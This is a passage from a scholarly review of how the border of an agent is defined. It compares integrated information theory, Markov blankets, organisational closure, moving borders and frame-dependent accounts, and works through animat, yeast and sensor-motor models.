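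The example works only because the elements are deterministic. If each element occasionally took the wrong state, S and E would sometimes differ, and a long recording would show what happens after they do. When a recording covers every element and every state occurs often enough, observing the system gives the same transition probabilities as intervening on it. IIT's objection is therefore decisive only for states that the system never visits and influences that nobody records, both of which are common in living things.

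Defenders of observation can reply that it is seldom possible to intervene on every element. A network of 300 two-state elements has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, too many for anyone to set the network to each one. Forcing a cell into an arbitrary chemical state might also kill it. Even the border in the yeast study came from interventions on a model, not on yeast.

This reply is strong against the full IIT calculation, but not against interventions in general. A researcher could sensibly use recordings to propose a few borders and then disturb a few elements to choose between them. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their autonomy measure for systems whose wiring we know. It handles the two cases in which one element controls the other, but not the one in which S and E determine the next state jointly. None of these measures can replace IIT's, because closure and integration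 do not vary together in evolved agents.

### A border around what a system makes

A border can also be causal without involving integrated information. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, uses organisational closure, which a system has if the interactions among its own parts produce its form. A whirlpool has this closure, although it needs a supply of energy. A living cell also makes its own parts, from simpler molecules that it takes in. Biologists call a system that produces and sustains itself in this way autopoietic. Farnsworth argues that an agent needs both organisational closure and a goal of its own, and that only organisms have so far shown both.

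This criterion gives the bacterium a more familiar border than IIT does. The cell builds its flagella, which carry it to the food it needs to keep building. The flagella therefore belong to the cell even if they send no signals back. The membrane also falls inside the border, because the cell makes it and could not hold its chemistry together without it. The animat has no border of this kind because it makes none of its own gates.

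The criterion is less clear about things an organism makes outside its body. A spider builds its web and depends on it for food, so the spider and web together seem to qualify, just as the spider alone does. Excluding the web because it does not directly help to make the spider's parts would also exclude the bacterium's flagella. Farnsworth suggests that integrated information might measure how unified a closed system is, but the definition does not use this measure.

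### Attempts to join IIT and the free energy principle

If a Markov blanket and IIT's border always fell in the same place, the choice of method would matter much less. Several recent works connect the two theories, but none compares the borders.

Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, derives the cause and effect repertoires of the 2014 version of IIT from the principle of maximum caliber. This principle chooses the most uncertain probabilities that fit the known constraints on a system's path through its states. Information is then how far the system's real dynamics depart from these probabilities. Earlier work had linked maximum caliber, for certain random dynamics, to active inference, the account of perception and action that grew out of the free energy principle. In one approximation for long sequences, Kearney's measure equals Bayesian surprise, which is how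 much new evidence changes a model's estimates.

This mathematical link is real, but it does not locate a border. Kearney assumes that the IIT system is the inside of something that receives signals from a blanket. Kearney also cites *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), an experiment on cultured neurons that found a rank correlation of 0.879 between Φ and Bayesian surprise. A correlation between two quantities inside a border does not show that either one explains why the border is there.

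Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, simulated agents that learn to steer round a track without touching the walls. They ran 1,000 tests for each of three agent sizes, with two, three or four internal binary variables. Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integration on a simple measure related to an early version of IIT. This correlation was strong in the largest agents, but weaker for the 2014 version. φ_s, the 2023 score that selects a border, had about zero correlation with how surprising each observation was. Langer and colleagues measured integration among the variables that each agent uses to represent the world, so the programmers had fixed the border in advance.

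Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves that expected free energy, a common version of free energy, does not determine φ_s. Expected free energy measures how far a prediction departs from preferred outcomes and how ambiguous the resulting observations would be. Tanabe considers networks in which every element copies one element, possibly itself, and does so correctly with probability η. If all the elements are on, the predictions for the next step are the same however the elements are connected. With two elements and η = 0.75, the expected free energy is 0.377 bits whether the elements copy each other or themselves, but φ_s is 0.658 if they copy each other and 0 if they copy themselves.

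For a single ring of n elements, Tanabe derives an exact formula under the 2026 version of IIT:

φ_s = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}

The first term is the loss at the weakest cut, which severs two links, and the second is the limit that the 2026 version places on predictable systems. If the connections instead form several separate loops, the whole network scores zero. The proof covers one step from one state. Predictions from a state in which the elements differ would reveal the wiring, as in the example of S and E. Tanabe does not claim that the two theories conflict.

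If we count the animat's sensors and motors as the blanket, it encloses A, B and C, and IIT draws its border around the same three elements. An added element that only relays signals from a sensor to A would also be inside the blanket, because it would interact with the world only through the sensor and those three elements. But IIT would leave it out, because none of the three affects it. If an animat's signals run only from sensors through internal elements to motors, the blanket still encloses the internal elements, but IIT draws no border around them.

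## Borders that move as the agent engages with its surroundings

Markov blankets and IIT's usual calculation both place a border around the animat's core and exclude its environment. Aguilera and colleagues accept IIT's measure of integration but deny that an agent must have a fixed border before it can interact with its environment. In their view, the border expands to include part of the environment while the agent is engaged with it, then shrinks back.

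### Enactive and extended accounts of mind

This view draws on two related accounts of the mind, the enactive and the extended. The enactive account holds that a mind is something an organism does as it interacts with its surroundings, so we cannot understand it by looking at the brain alone. The extended account adds that a tool can be part of the mind while someone is using it. For example, a blind person walking with a cane feels the pavement at its tip and hardly notices the cane itself. If the cane cracks, the person notices it as an object to examine.

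The philosopher Martin Heidegger described this kind of change, and Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) tested for it experimentally in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*. While people used a tool smoothly, fluctuations in their behaviour were correlated over time, and a disturbance weakened the correlation. Dotov and colleagues concluded that person and tool had formed a single "extended device", which the disturbance broke up. But many natural systems fluctuate in a similar way, so the pattern shows that the interaction changed but not where any border was. IIT offers a more direct test, since we can compare the score of the agent alone with the score of the agent plus part of its environment.

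Aguilera and colleagues also use this comparison to reinterpret interactional asymmetry, Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent sometimes change the conditions of its exchange with the environment. They object that this requirement makes the researcher choose both the individual and the conditions in advance. They propose that an agent regulates its contact with the world through changes in its border.

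### A sensor, a motor and an environment

The model has three units, a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Each is either on (+1) or off (−1). The environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment, all with a strength of 1. Each unit also influences its own next state with a strength of 0.25. The motor also influences the sensor with a strength J, the only connection strength that varies.

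The probability that a unit will be on at the next step is

P(on) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2h))

where h is the sum of the unit's inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. Suppose that the sensor and motor are both on. The formula gives these probabilities that the sensor will stay on:

| Feedback from motor to sensor (J) | Environment on | Environment off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 18% |
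| 1.1 | 99% | 67% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 99% |

With no feedback, the environment largely determines what the sensor does. When J is 3, the environment hardly affects the sensor, and Aguilera and colleagues describe the agent as practically "blind" to its surroundings.

When Φ is calculated with the 2014 version of IIT, only two sets can score above zero: the agent (SM) and the agent plus its environment (SME). The other pairs have connections in only one direction. With strong feedback, SM scores higher, so the border lies around the agent. With weak feedback, SME scores higher, because the only substantial loop runs through the environment. When J is about 1.1, which set scores higher depends on the state of the three units, so the border shifts as that state changes. Because the two sets differ by a single unit, they cannot both be local maxima, so the border shifts even under the weaker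 condition for a causal border.

This result is consistent with IIT's mathematics, which analyses a system state by state and allows the set with the most integrated information to change from one state to the next. The disagreement is over what to call the agent. On IIT's usual reading, one entity replaces another, whereas Aguilera and colleagues see a single agent that opens and closes its loops with the world.

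### A measure of agency

To measure how far the border shifts, they subtract one score from the other in each state, ΔΦ = Φ_SM − Φ_SME, and then calculate

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

The angle brackets mean an average over time. The first term is the mean size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and the second is the size of the mean difference. Suppose a system spends half its time in each of two states, with these invented values:

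| | ΔΦ in state 1 | ΔΦ in state 2 | Mean size | Size of mean | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM always wins | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The winner alternates | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the same set always wins, all the differences have the same sign, so the two terms are equal. If the winner changes, positive and negative differences partly cancel in the second term but not in the first. In the three-unit model, A is above zero only in a narrow range around J = 1.1.

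Calling this quantity "agency" seems premature, because it shows that the border moved but not what caused the move. In the three-unit model, the states change partly by chance and the agent has no goal, so a positive A does not show that the agent controls its contact with the world. The measure also has the same value if we swap the two sets, so it does not identify which of them is the agent. The researchers had to decide that by labelling one unit "environment".

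### Agents that look for light

Aguilera and colleagues then gave the agent the task of spending as much time as possible in the light. Its world has two squares, one lit and one dark, and unit E now records which square the agent is in. The light changes squares with a probability of 1/32 at each step.

They fixed the strength of the links between agent and world at one of 36 values from 0.1 to 3.5. Weaker links also make the sensor noisier. If nothing else influences the sensor, it is correct 55% of the time at a strength of 0.1, 88% at 1 and 99.9% at 3.5. For each value, a genetic algorithm adjusted the connections inside the agent over 5,000 generations of 100 agents each.

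The agent's score is the geometric mean of the time it spends in the light when the light is on the left and the time it spends there when the light is on the right. An agent that never leaves one square therefore scores 0, and one that moves at random scores 0.5. The best agents reached only about 0.65, at the stronger settings.

Aguilera and colleagues calculated A for the 20 best agents at each setting, from simulations of 10,000 steps. At most settings, the majority had a value of zero, but around a strength of 1, most were above zero. A few agents with stronger links also had high values. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task is possible but difficult around 1, so the agent has to combine several noisy readings, while with stronger links it can just react to what it senses.

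These results do not show that a shifting border helps an agent find the light. Around 1, the links to the world may be about as strong as those inside the agent, in which case neither set would consistently be the more integrated, whatever the task. A comparison with unselected agents at the same setting would help test this explanation, but the study does not report one. The researchers also did not hold the border fixed to see whether performance fell. The highest scores came at settings where most agents had an A of zero. Aguilera and colleagues take this to mean that success does not require agency, but it could equally mean that these agents have stable borders and that A measures something other than agency.

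### Very large networks

A border that shifts among three units might not shift among billions. Nobody can run the full IIT calculation on a network of that size, but Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, found a simplified version that works for networks of infinite size. They divided each network into regions whose units all have the same connections. It is then enough to follow each region's average activity m, which runs from −1 (all off) to 1 (all on). For a single region with internal connections of strength J,

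m(t+1) = tanh(J × m(t))

This network has a critical point at J = 1. The average activity settles at zero when J is lower, and either most units end up on or most end up off when J is higher.

Aguilera and Di Paolo changed several of IIT's assumptions:

- They measured only effects, leaving out causes.
- They followed these effects over many steps instead of one, adding noise to the cut connections at every step.
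- They let the elements outside the set keep running normally.
- They calculated φ for the whole set as a single mechanism, instead of the system-level Φ.

In the single-region network of N units, the weakest cut removes the influence of one unit, which weakens the connections by a fraction 1/N. Each unit's average activity usually changes by an amount proportional to 1/N, so the total change over all N units stays finite however large the network is. But at the critical point, a tiny change in connection strength has a very large effect on average activity, so the score grows without limit as J approaches 1 from above. Aguilera and Di Paolo conclude that a growing system has to stay near a critical point for its integration to keep growing.

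To find a border, they connected an agent region A, which influences itself, to an environment region E, which does not. Near the critical point, the scores of A and of the two regions together both grow without limit, so they compared how fast each one grows. Their formulas give the ratio

φ_A ÷ φ_AE = J_AA ÷ (J_AE × J_EA)

where J_AA is the strength of the agent's direct influence on itself, and J_AE × J_EA is the strength of its influence on itself through the environment. The agent is the more integrated unit if the direct loop is stronger than the loop through the world.

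In Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, the agent also has separate sensor and motor regions, with feedback from motor to sensor as in the three-unit model. In both models, the strengths of the two loops add up to 2 at the critical point:

| Agent | Coupling with the world | Direct loop | Loop through the world | More integrated unit |
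|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.64 | Agent |
| One region | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | Agent plus environment |
| Sensor and motor | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.51 | Agent |
| Sensor and motor | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.73 | Agent plus environment |

This explains more clearly than the three-unit model when the world belongs inside the border. But the border in each row depends on fixed connection strengths, so it does not move from moment to moment. The study shows that an agent's border can include its environment, which is only part of what Aguilera and colleagues claimed in 2018.

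Measured integration also depends on how IIT treats the elements outside a candidate system. Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, measured the integration of three quarters of a network under different treatments of the rest. When the remaining units ran normally, integration peaked near the critical point and grew with the size of the network. When Aguilera froze them, as the 2014 version of IIT does with outside elements, this growth disappeared. When they produced random noise, the growth occurred instead in a network with stronger connections.

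Aguilera concludes that only a measure that lets the environment keep changing can be correct. This assumes that integration should peak at the critical point, which a supporter of IIT need not accept. Aguilera acknowledges that IIT is about how states constrain one another rather than a system's overall dynamics. Holding the environment fixed is a deliberate way to isolate what a system does to itself. Aguilera calculated a version of Φ for a network with one region and found that it also grew at the critical point, but did not use Φ to compare an agent with its environment.

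In the same study, adding units to the network was enough to move the border outwards. With the stronger coupling to the world, the agent alone was more integrated in networks of 8 or 16 units, but the agent plus its environment was more integrated in networks of 64 or 128. This is a practical reason to distrust borders found in small models.

Aguilera and Di Paolo also asked whether an agent could stay integrated in different environments. They tuned an agent with two regions to keep its score high at five coupling strengths from 0.8 to 1.2. After tuning, the regions inhibited each other, and the agent's score could grow without limit at any coupling between about −1.21 and 1.21, so it no longer needed one exact setting. They required the two regions together to score at least as high as either region alone, but did not compare them with a set that included the environment. The result therefore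 shows that the agent stays integrated but leaves open whether its border stays in place.

### Is the animat's stable border a finding?

In the macro-agent study by Albantakis and colleagues, every candidate set that includes a sensor or a motor scores zero, because the seven elements contain no path from the motors back to the sensors. In the simulation, the motors do affect the sensors through the world, by changing the animat's position, but that position is not one of the seven elements.

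If we added the animat's position to the model, the sensors, core, motors and position would form a strongly connected set, which could score above zero. The block would still be outside the border, because nothing the animat does affects how it falls. But if we replaced their separate positions with the horizontal distance between them, that distance would be part of the loop, so part of what happens to the block would be inside the border. How far the border can extend therefore depends on whether we include the world in the model and which variables we use to describe it.

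Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that one can predict the animat's internal dynamics only within the larger system of agent and environment. Aguilera goes further in criticizing an earlier animat study, arguing that ignoring the environment may leave out important contributions to the animat's integration.

The sensors and motors are therefore excluded because of what the researchers modelled. The grouping of A, B and C is closer to a real finding, because the calculation could have yielded a smaller set. The doubt about the sensors and motors also applies to the stable border around the eight yeast proteins, since that model contains no environment that the cell could act on.

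The best reply is that a fuller model might leave the border where it is. In IIT, a set's score depends on its weakest cut, so even a strongly connected set can score low. In the three-unit model, the whole environment is a single unit that influences the sensor about as strongly as the motor does. Real surroundings have a vast number of parts, most of which hardly respond to the agent, while the neurons in a brain respond to one another constantly. If the loop through the world is much weaker than the loops inside the agent, leaving it out of the model does not misplace the border. On this view, the moving border also results from what was modelled, because the researchers made the world so small and responsive.

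This reply is plausible for an animal looking at a distant object, but less so for someone using a tool, whose movements and sensations depend closely on each other. It is also a prediction about a calculation that the animat study did not include. Adding the animat's position to the model and repeating the analysis in many states would be a fairer test than a model with no world or a one-unit world.

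Even if the border moved in such a test, we would still need to explain what makes the agent the same agent throughout. A natural answer is that the agent is the part that always stays inside the border, which in the three-unit model is the sensor and motor. That would give the agent a stable border, and the moving border would only show which parts of the world the agent is engaged with.

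## Borders chosen by the observer

On the view that borders move, a blind person's cane is inside the border during a walk and outside it afterwards. A simpler explanation is that we can describe the person with or without the cane, and nothing in the world makes either description the right one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a general version of this position in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that someone has to make before the question has an answer.

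### The case for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a border, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. A frame includes a choice for each condition. They claim that nearly every agent has many plausible borders, and that important properties of the agent depend on which border is chosen.

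One of their examples, taken from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, is a program that learns by trial and error and uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Suppose the program sees one of two pictures, equally often, and should press left for one and right for the other. Its early layers currently produce the same output for both pictures, and it presses at random. If the agent is the whole network, it is doing badly, because it could learn to press correctly every time but is correct only half the time. If the agent is only the last few layers, the early layers are part of its environment, and it receives the same input whichever picture appears. It could not be correct more than half the time, so its random presses are already optimal.

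They argue that the other conditions also depend on a frame. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were 20 degrees, so we need to specify which goals count. A fixed rule that gives each input its own output is adaptive if adapting means any change of output, but not if the rule itself has to change.

These examples are good evidence that we should state which border we are using, but weaker evidence for Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice is arbitrary. A person weighs more with a stick than without one, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer, because we have weighed two different things. The whole network and its last few layers are also two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also depends on the other three conditions. That reply defends their thesis about agency, but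 it doesn't show that borders are arbitrary. To show this, they would need to establish that no fact about a system makes one of its plausible borders more correct than the others, and according to IIT there is such a fact. They also acknowledge that they have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically or proved their main claim.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that seems to leave less to the observer. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

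Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it sometimes slips in the opposite direction. There is cheese in one of the end squares. These are its chances of getting the cheese:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | If it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
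| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will choose right in the first case and left in the other two, if it has had enough trials to learn about the change. To test for this, the experimenter gives each variable in the model a "mechanism variable", which sets how that variable depends on its causes, then changes one mechanism at a time and checks which others change.

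A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes elsewhere but stops responding when the variable no longer affects anything. A variable is a goal if the decision rule still responds to it after the experimenter removes its effects on other variables. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would ignore changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the agents correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

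Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on how much of the world the model includes. The thermostat alone is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels "decision" and "goal" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. This relativity is mild because all three models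 reasonably describe the same designer's work.

The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail, which matters more for borders. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward from each action. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to predict rewards accurately, while a model with fewer variables contains only one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

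In another example, a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. They may well be right, but their judgement that the human and the robot are two agents cannot have come from the procedure.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The test finds an agent if we draw the mouse model with mechanism variables, but not if we draw essentially the same model without them. They instead measure how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. A mouse that can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. This measure needs no mechanism variables,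 but the researcher still has to choose which variable might be a decision and which outcomes might be its goal.

### The border as an experimental setting

Several works from 2026 treat the border as something the researcher sets. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) models agents and their environment as parts of one dynamical system, and in principle allows any division between them. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make the border, the scale of observation and the number of time steps "parts of the experimental specification". In one of their simulations, they treat ten cells in a long row as the agent and the rest as its environment. They flip one cell, run the simulation again and record which later states differ. This lets them measure how far a disturbance spreads out of the agent, how far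 one spreads into it, and how much of one remains inside.

They also built controllers for a simple regulation task. Some succeeded and others failed, but all had identical scores on these measures. The flow of influence across a chosen border is therefore not enough to measure agency. LuValle and colleagues suggest that future work check whether results hold across several plausible borders. This would be valuable because a result that appears with only one border may tell us more about the choice of border than about the system.

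*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends choosing the border to suit the capability we want to explain. Software that only recommends an action is a digital agent. To count it as a physical agent, we have to include the equipment that carries out the action and the measurements used to judge the result. An object in a robot's grip usually remains part of the environment. This is sensible advice for engineers, who can leave out a robot's battery when explaining how it grips but have to include it when explaining how long it can work.

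A border can also come from optimisation. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the useful work a system does towards a goal, divided by the information it irreversibly processes. A second measure divides the same work by the information the system preserves. Fagan draws the border where both measures are highest. In an invented example of the first measure, a system does 10 units of work and processes 5 nats, so it scores 2. Adding a motor that contributes 4 units of work and processes 1 more nat raises the score to 14/6 ≈ 2.33, so the motor belongs inside the border. Adding instead a part that processes 1 nat and contributes no work lowers the score to 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so that part belongs outside.

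This gives a definite reason to include or exclude each part, but the goal comes from outside the system. If the motor's work did not serve the chosen goal, the motor would fall outside the border. Fagan therefore calls identifying the system a modelling decision, even though the final selection comes from a calculation.

### Does IIT remove the assumption or move it?

IIT needs no goal, but its calculation cannot start without a model. The yeast study shows how much the modeller provides:

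| Input | In the yeast study | Can IIT's own rules change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Proteins | They can group elements but not split them |
| States | Present or absent | They can define states for groups, but not for the smallest elements |
| Time step | One update of the model | They can combine steps but not divide them |
| Collection searched | Eight connected proteins | Only by adding elements to the model |
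| Probabilities of past states | All equal | No, the theory fixes them |

The calculation then determines which subsets are mechanisms, how integrated each candidate system is, and where the borders are. In the yeast study, Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they can infer the causal structure of only the specific model they analysed.

The time step alone can change the border. Suppose two elements copy each other at every step, so IIT places one border around the pair. A modeller whose equipment is half as fast sets the elements' states and records them two steps later, when each element has its original state back. In the slower model, each element keeps its own state, so IIT places a separate border around each. The slower model makes correct predictions, and the modeller had no view about where the border should be.

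Giving all past states the same probability is also less neutral than it looks, because the probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the states. Suppose a switch turns on only if the room was cold. If the model lists the room's states as cold and warm, each has a probability of 1/2, and finding the switch on provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the model lists cold, warm and hot, each has a probability of 1/3, and the same observation provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

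IIT still depends on the modeller's choice of model, but it is progress because the modeller no longer chooses which elements fall inside the border. Someone who builds a seven-element animat probably expects all of it to be the agent, but the calculation selects only three of its elements.

Supporters of IIT can reply that we can add units without limit to the "universe" in which Albantakis and colleagues search for borders. In principle, this would eliminate any bias from leaving things out. But the search soon becomes impractical, because each added element doubles the number of candidate sets, and 100 elements form more than 10³⁰. Adding elements can also move the border, as Aguilera found when the border in larger networks included the environment, so a border found in a small model is an estimate with an unknown error.

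Dependence on the model doesn't necessarily make the border a matter of choice. Astronomers' estimates of a planet's mass also depend on their models, and we still think the planet has a definite mass. But those estimates converge as the models improve. IIT's borders might converge too, but we would need results from a series of increasingly complete models of one system to know.

Another reply is that IIT's own rule for scale, which Marshall and colleagues refined in 2026, takes the choice of elements away from the modeller. The rule does make it harder to build a preferred border into the elements, but its search can only combine what is already in the model. It would help a modeller who started with the fast steps, but not one who had only the slow ones. Albantakis and colleagues imagine continuing down to "hypothetical atomic units" of causal power. If no such units exist, or we cannot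 model them, every search has to start from a level that somebody chose.

Biehl raises the separate problem that an integrated set may not be something that acts. An early account of IIT describes such sets as having "ports-in" and "ports-out" that connect them to their surroundings. Biehl notes the resemblance to perception and action, but knows of no formal definition of which events at these ports count as either, and proposes definitions of both. An entity acts if the same surroundings could have occurred with a different entity that would have continued differently, so no one could have predicted from the surroundings alone what would happen next. Its perceptions are groups of possible surroundings, sorted by how they affect what it does next.

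Albantakis and colleagues later filled part of this gap with work on actual causes, which can identify what caused an animat's motors to switch on. But they had already decided that the motors' states were the actions.

The 2014 version of IIT also has no rule for deciding which integrated set at one step is the same entity as a set at the next. This matters for entities that move, such as a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life simulation. Biehl considers solving this by grouping elements across time, but notes that if one group contains cell 1 now and cell 2 at the next step, no entity can consist of cell 1 alone at both steps, even in a run where nothing moves.

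### Dependence on a model and dependence on interests

In IIT, a system's borders depend on the model used to describe it, but not on what the observer cares about. Two people who use the same model and the same version of the formula will get the same result, even if one of them cares only about half of the system. Similarly, a census of one town will identify the same oldest person whomever the census-taker hoped to find, though a census of another town would identify someone else.

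For example, Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of at least eight two-state elements, where the number of elements is not a multiple of three. Each element turns on if an odd number of elements were on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. Mayeux proves that, in every state, the whole ring has a higher φ_s than any smaller set within it. The proof doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but the border still depends on the formula, since the ring is deterministic and would score zero under Mayner and colleagues' 2026 revision.

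*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position outside IIT. It defines agents relative to choices such as what counts as outside, how to group states and how far ahead to look. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices specify the level of description and stay fixed across the paper's comparisons. *Physical AI*, by contrast, openly makes the border depend on what we want to explain, and in Fagan's theory interests affect the border through the goal.

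The distinction also limits Barandiaran and colleagues' argument that an observer cannot supply an agent's border without an infinite regress. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument. The argument works against the view that a border exists only once some agent has drawn it, but not against frame-dependence. A car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train, whether or not anyone measures either. Similarly, a person with a stick could be an agent relative to certain variables even if nobody chose those variables. However, physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have not yet provided anything comparable for agents.

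Researchers' interests can still influence IIT's borders indirectly, because they affect which models researchers build. The yeast model contains proteins that regulate cell division because its makers wanted to explain cell division. Someone studying how yeast digests sugar would choose other proteins and might find another border. To test whether this matters, we could combine the two models and repeat the calculation. If the original borders stayed the same, the researchers' interests would have determined only which borders they found. If the borders changed, we would have to treat the earlier ones as features of incomplete models, even though both calculations were correct.

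## Whether the calculation yields one definite border

Two people who apply the same version of IIT to the same model should find the same border, but the 2014 formula often has many answers, so they may find different ones. This problem affects the theory's main biological case, the model of the protein network that regulates cell division in fission yeast.

### The border in the yeast model

Each of the model's nine proteins is either present or absent. At each update, a protein appears if its activating signals exceed its inhibiting ones by more than a set threshold, disappears if the difference is below the threshold, and otherwise stays as it was. Normal division takes the network through a sequence of nine states, and 378 of the 512 possible states lead to the last of them. SK, the protein that sends signals but receives none, starts the cycle.

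Marshall and colleagues scored every set of the other eight proteins in the final state, where they also found the 49 mechanisms. Only five sets had a Φ above zero, and three of those were local maxima:

| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Those three plus Cdc2/13*, Wee1 and Cdc25 | 0.001 |

If an experimenter holds any one protein from the three-protein set in its final state, more starting states lead to the normal end state. No other protein in the model has this effect. Marshall and colleagues predict that deleting all three genes from real yeast would have a greater effect than the combined effects of deleting each gene separately. This experiment would test whether the three proteins act jointly, but not where the cell's border is.

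Marshall and colleagues could analyse eight of the nine states in the sequence, and the border around all eight proteins holds in each of them. The second state has no score because SK is off by then, and with SK held off, no earlier state of the other eight proteins leads to it. Under IIT 4.0, one would infer that SK was on one step earlier, so this gap probably comes from the 2014 method, not the network.

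This border depends on both the network's wiring and its state. In a state outside the sequence, with only SK present, the only local maximum is a set of six proteins. A stripped-down network that goes through the same sequence does not keep a stable border. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the eight proteins maintain their border by controlling one another during division.

The model leaves out most of a real cell, including the membrane, which might lie outside the border. Marshall and colleagues say that a larger model, backed by experiments, would have to confirm that the eight proteins still form a unit once the rest of the cell is included.

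The software also used a shortcut to compute the scores, testing only the cuts that separate one protein from the rest. For eight proteins, that is 16 of the 254 possible one-way cuts. Skipping cuts can only raise the computed Φ, so the true value for all eight may be below 0.431. The shortcut doesn't affect the three-protein set, because any cut through three elements separates one of them from the other two.

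### How ties produce many answers

In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) object that the published figures are arbitrary choices among equally valid ones. (Walker also co-wrote the yeast study.) The problem comes from ties, which can occur even in a network of two gates.

Suppose A is an AND gate and B is an OR gate, each gate receives input from both, and both are off. To find the cause of A being off, the 2014 procedure looks for the purview over which A has the most irreducible constraint. There are three candidates:

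- **A alone.** A being off raises the probability that A was off before from 1/2 to 2/3, so φ is 1/6.
- **B alone.** The same reasoning gives 1/6.
- **A and B together.** The only earlier state that A rules out is the one with both gates on, so the other three have a probability of 1/3 each. The weakest cut keeps the constraint on one gate and drops the constraint on the other, which again makes a difference of 1/6.

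The formula takes the maximum, but all three are equal. The tie matters because the 2014 Φ depends on the probabilities attached to the chosen purview as well as on the number 1/6. If a cut destroys A's mechanism, the mechanism contributes φ multiplied by the distance its causes and effects have to move. If we choose both gates as the purview for A's cause and for its effect, the contribution is 1/6 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 5/36 ≈ 0.139. If we choose A alone for both, it is 1/6 × (1/6 + 1/4) = 5/72 ≈ 0.069.

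The choice can also determine whether there is a border. Suppose we choose purviews so that A's cause and effect both concern A, and B's both concern B. Cutting the link from B to A then leaves every mechanism unchanged, so Φ is zero and the two gates are not one entity. If we choose the largest purviews instead, every cut changes something and Φ is 0.09. Hanson and Walker find 83 possible values of Φ for this pair of gates.

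A program that follows every possible choice whenever there is a tie produced a single value for only one of ten small published systems, the photodiode made of two elements that copy each other. For three of the ten, the possible values include both zero and positive numbers. One of these three, the three-protein set from the yeast model, has 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, including the published figure of 0.09.

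If the three proteins score 0, they would have no border of their own. If they score 0.83, that is higher than the published figure for all eight proteins, so under exclusion the three would be the entity and the eight would not. Hanson and Walker expect similar results for larger sets, but could not analyse them because the calculation would have taken too long, so we do not know whether the eight-protein border holds. The local condition compares the eight only with sets that differ by one protein, so the three-protein score does not affect it. But those sets, and the eight themselves, may also have many possible scores.

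The range of 0 to 0.83 may overstate the problem. Hanson and Walker's program breaks ties separately before and after each cut, so a mechanism the cut did not affect can count as having changed. Requiring the same choice before and after a cut would rule out some of the 244 values, but not the zero for the AND and OR gates, which comes from making the same choices throughout.

Several researchers had already noticed the ties and proposed ways to break them. Hanson and Walker tried four of these on the ten systems:

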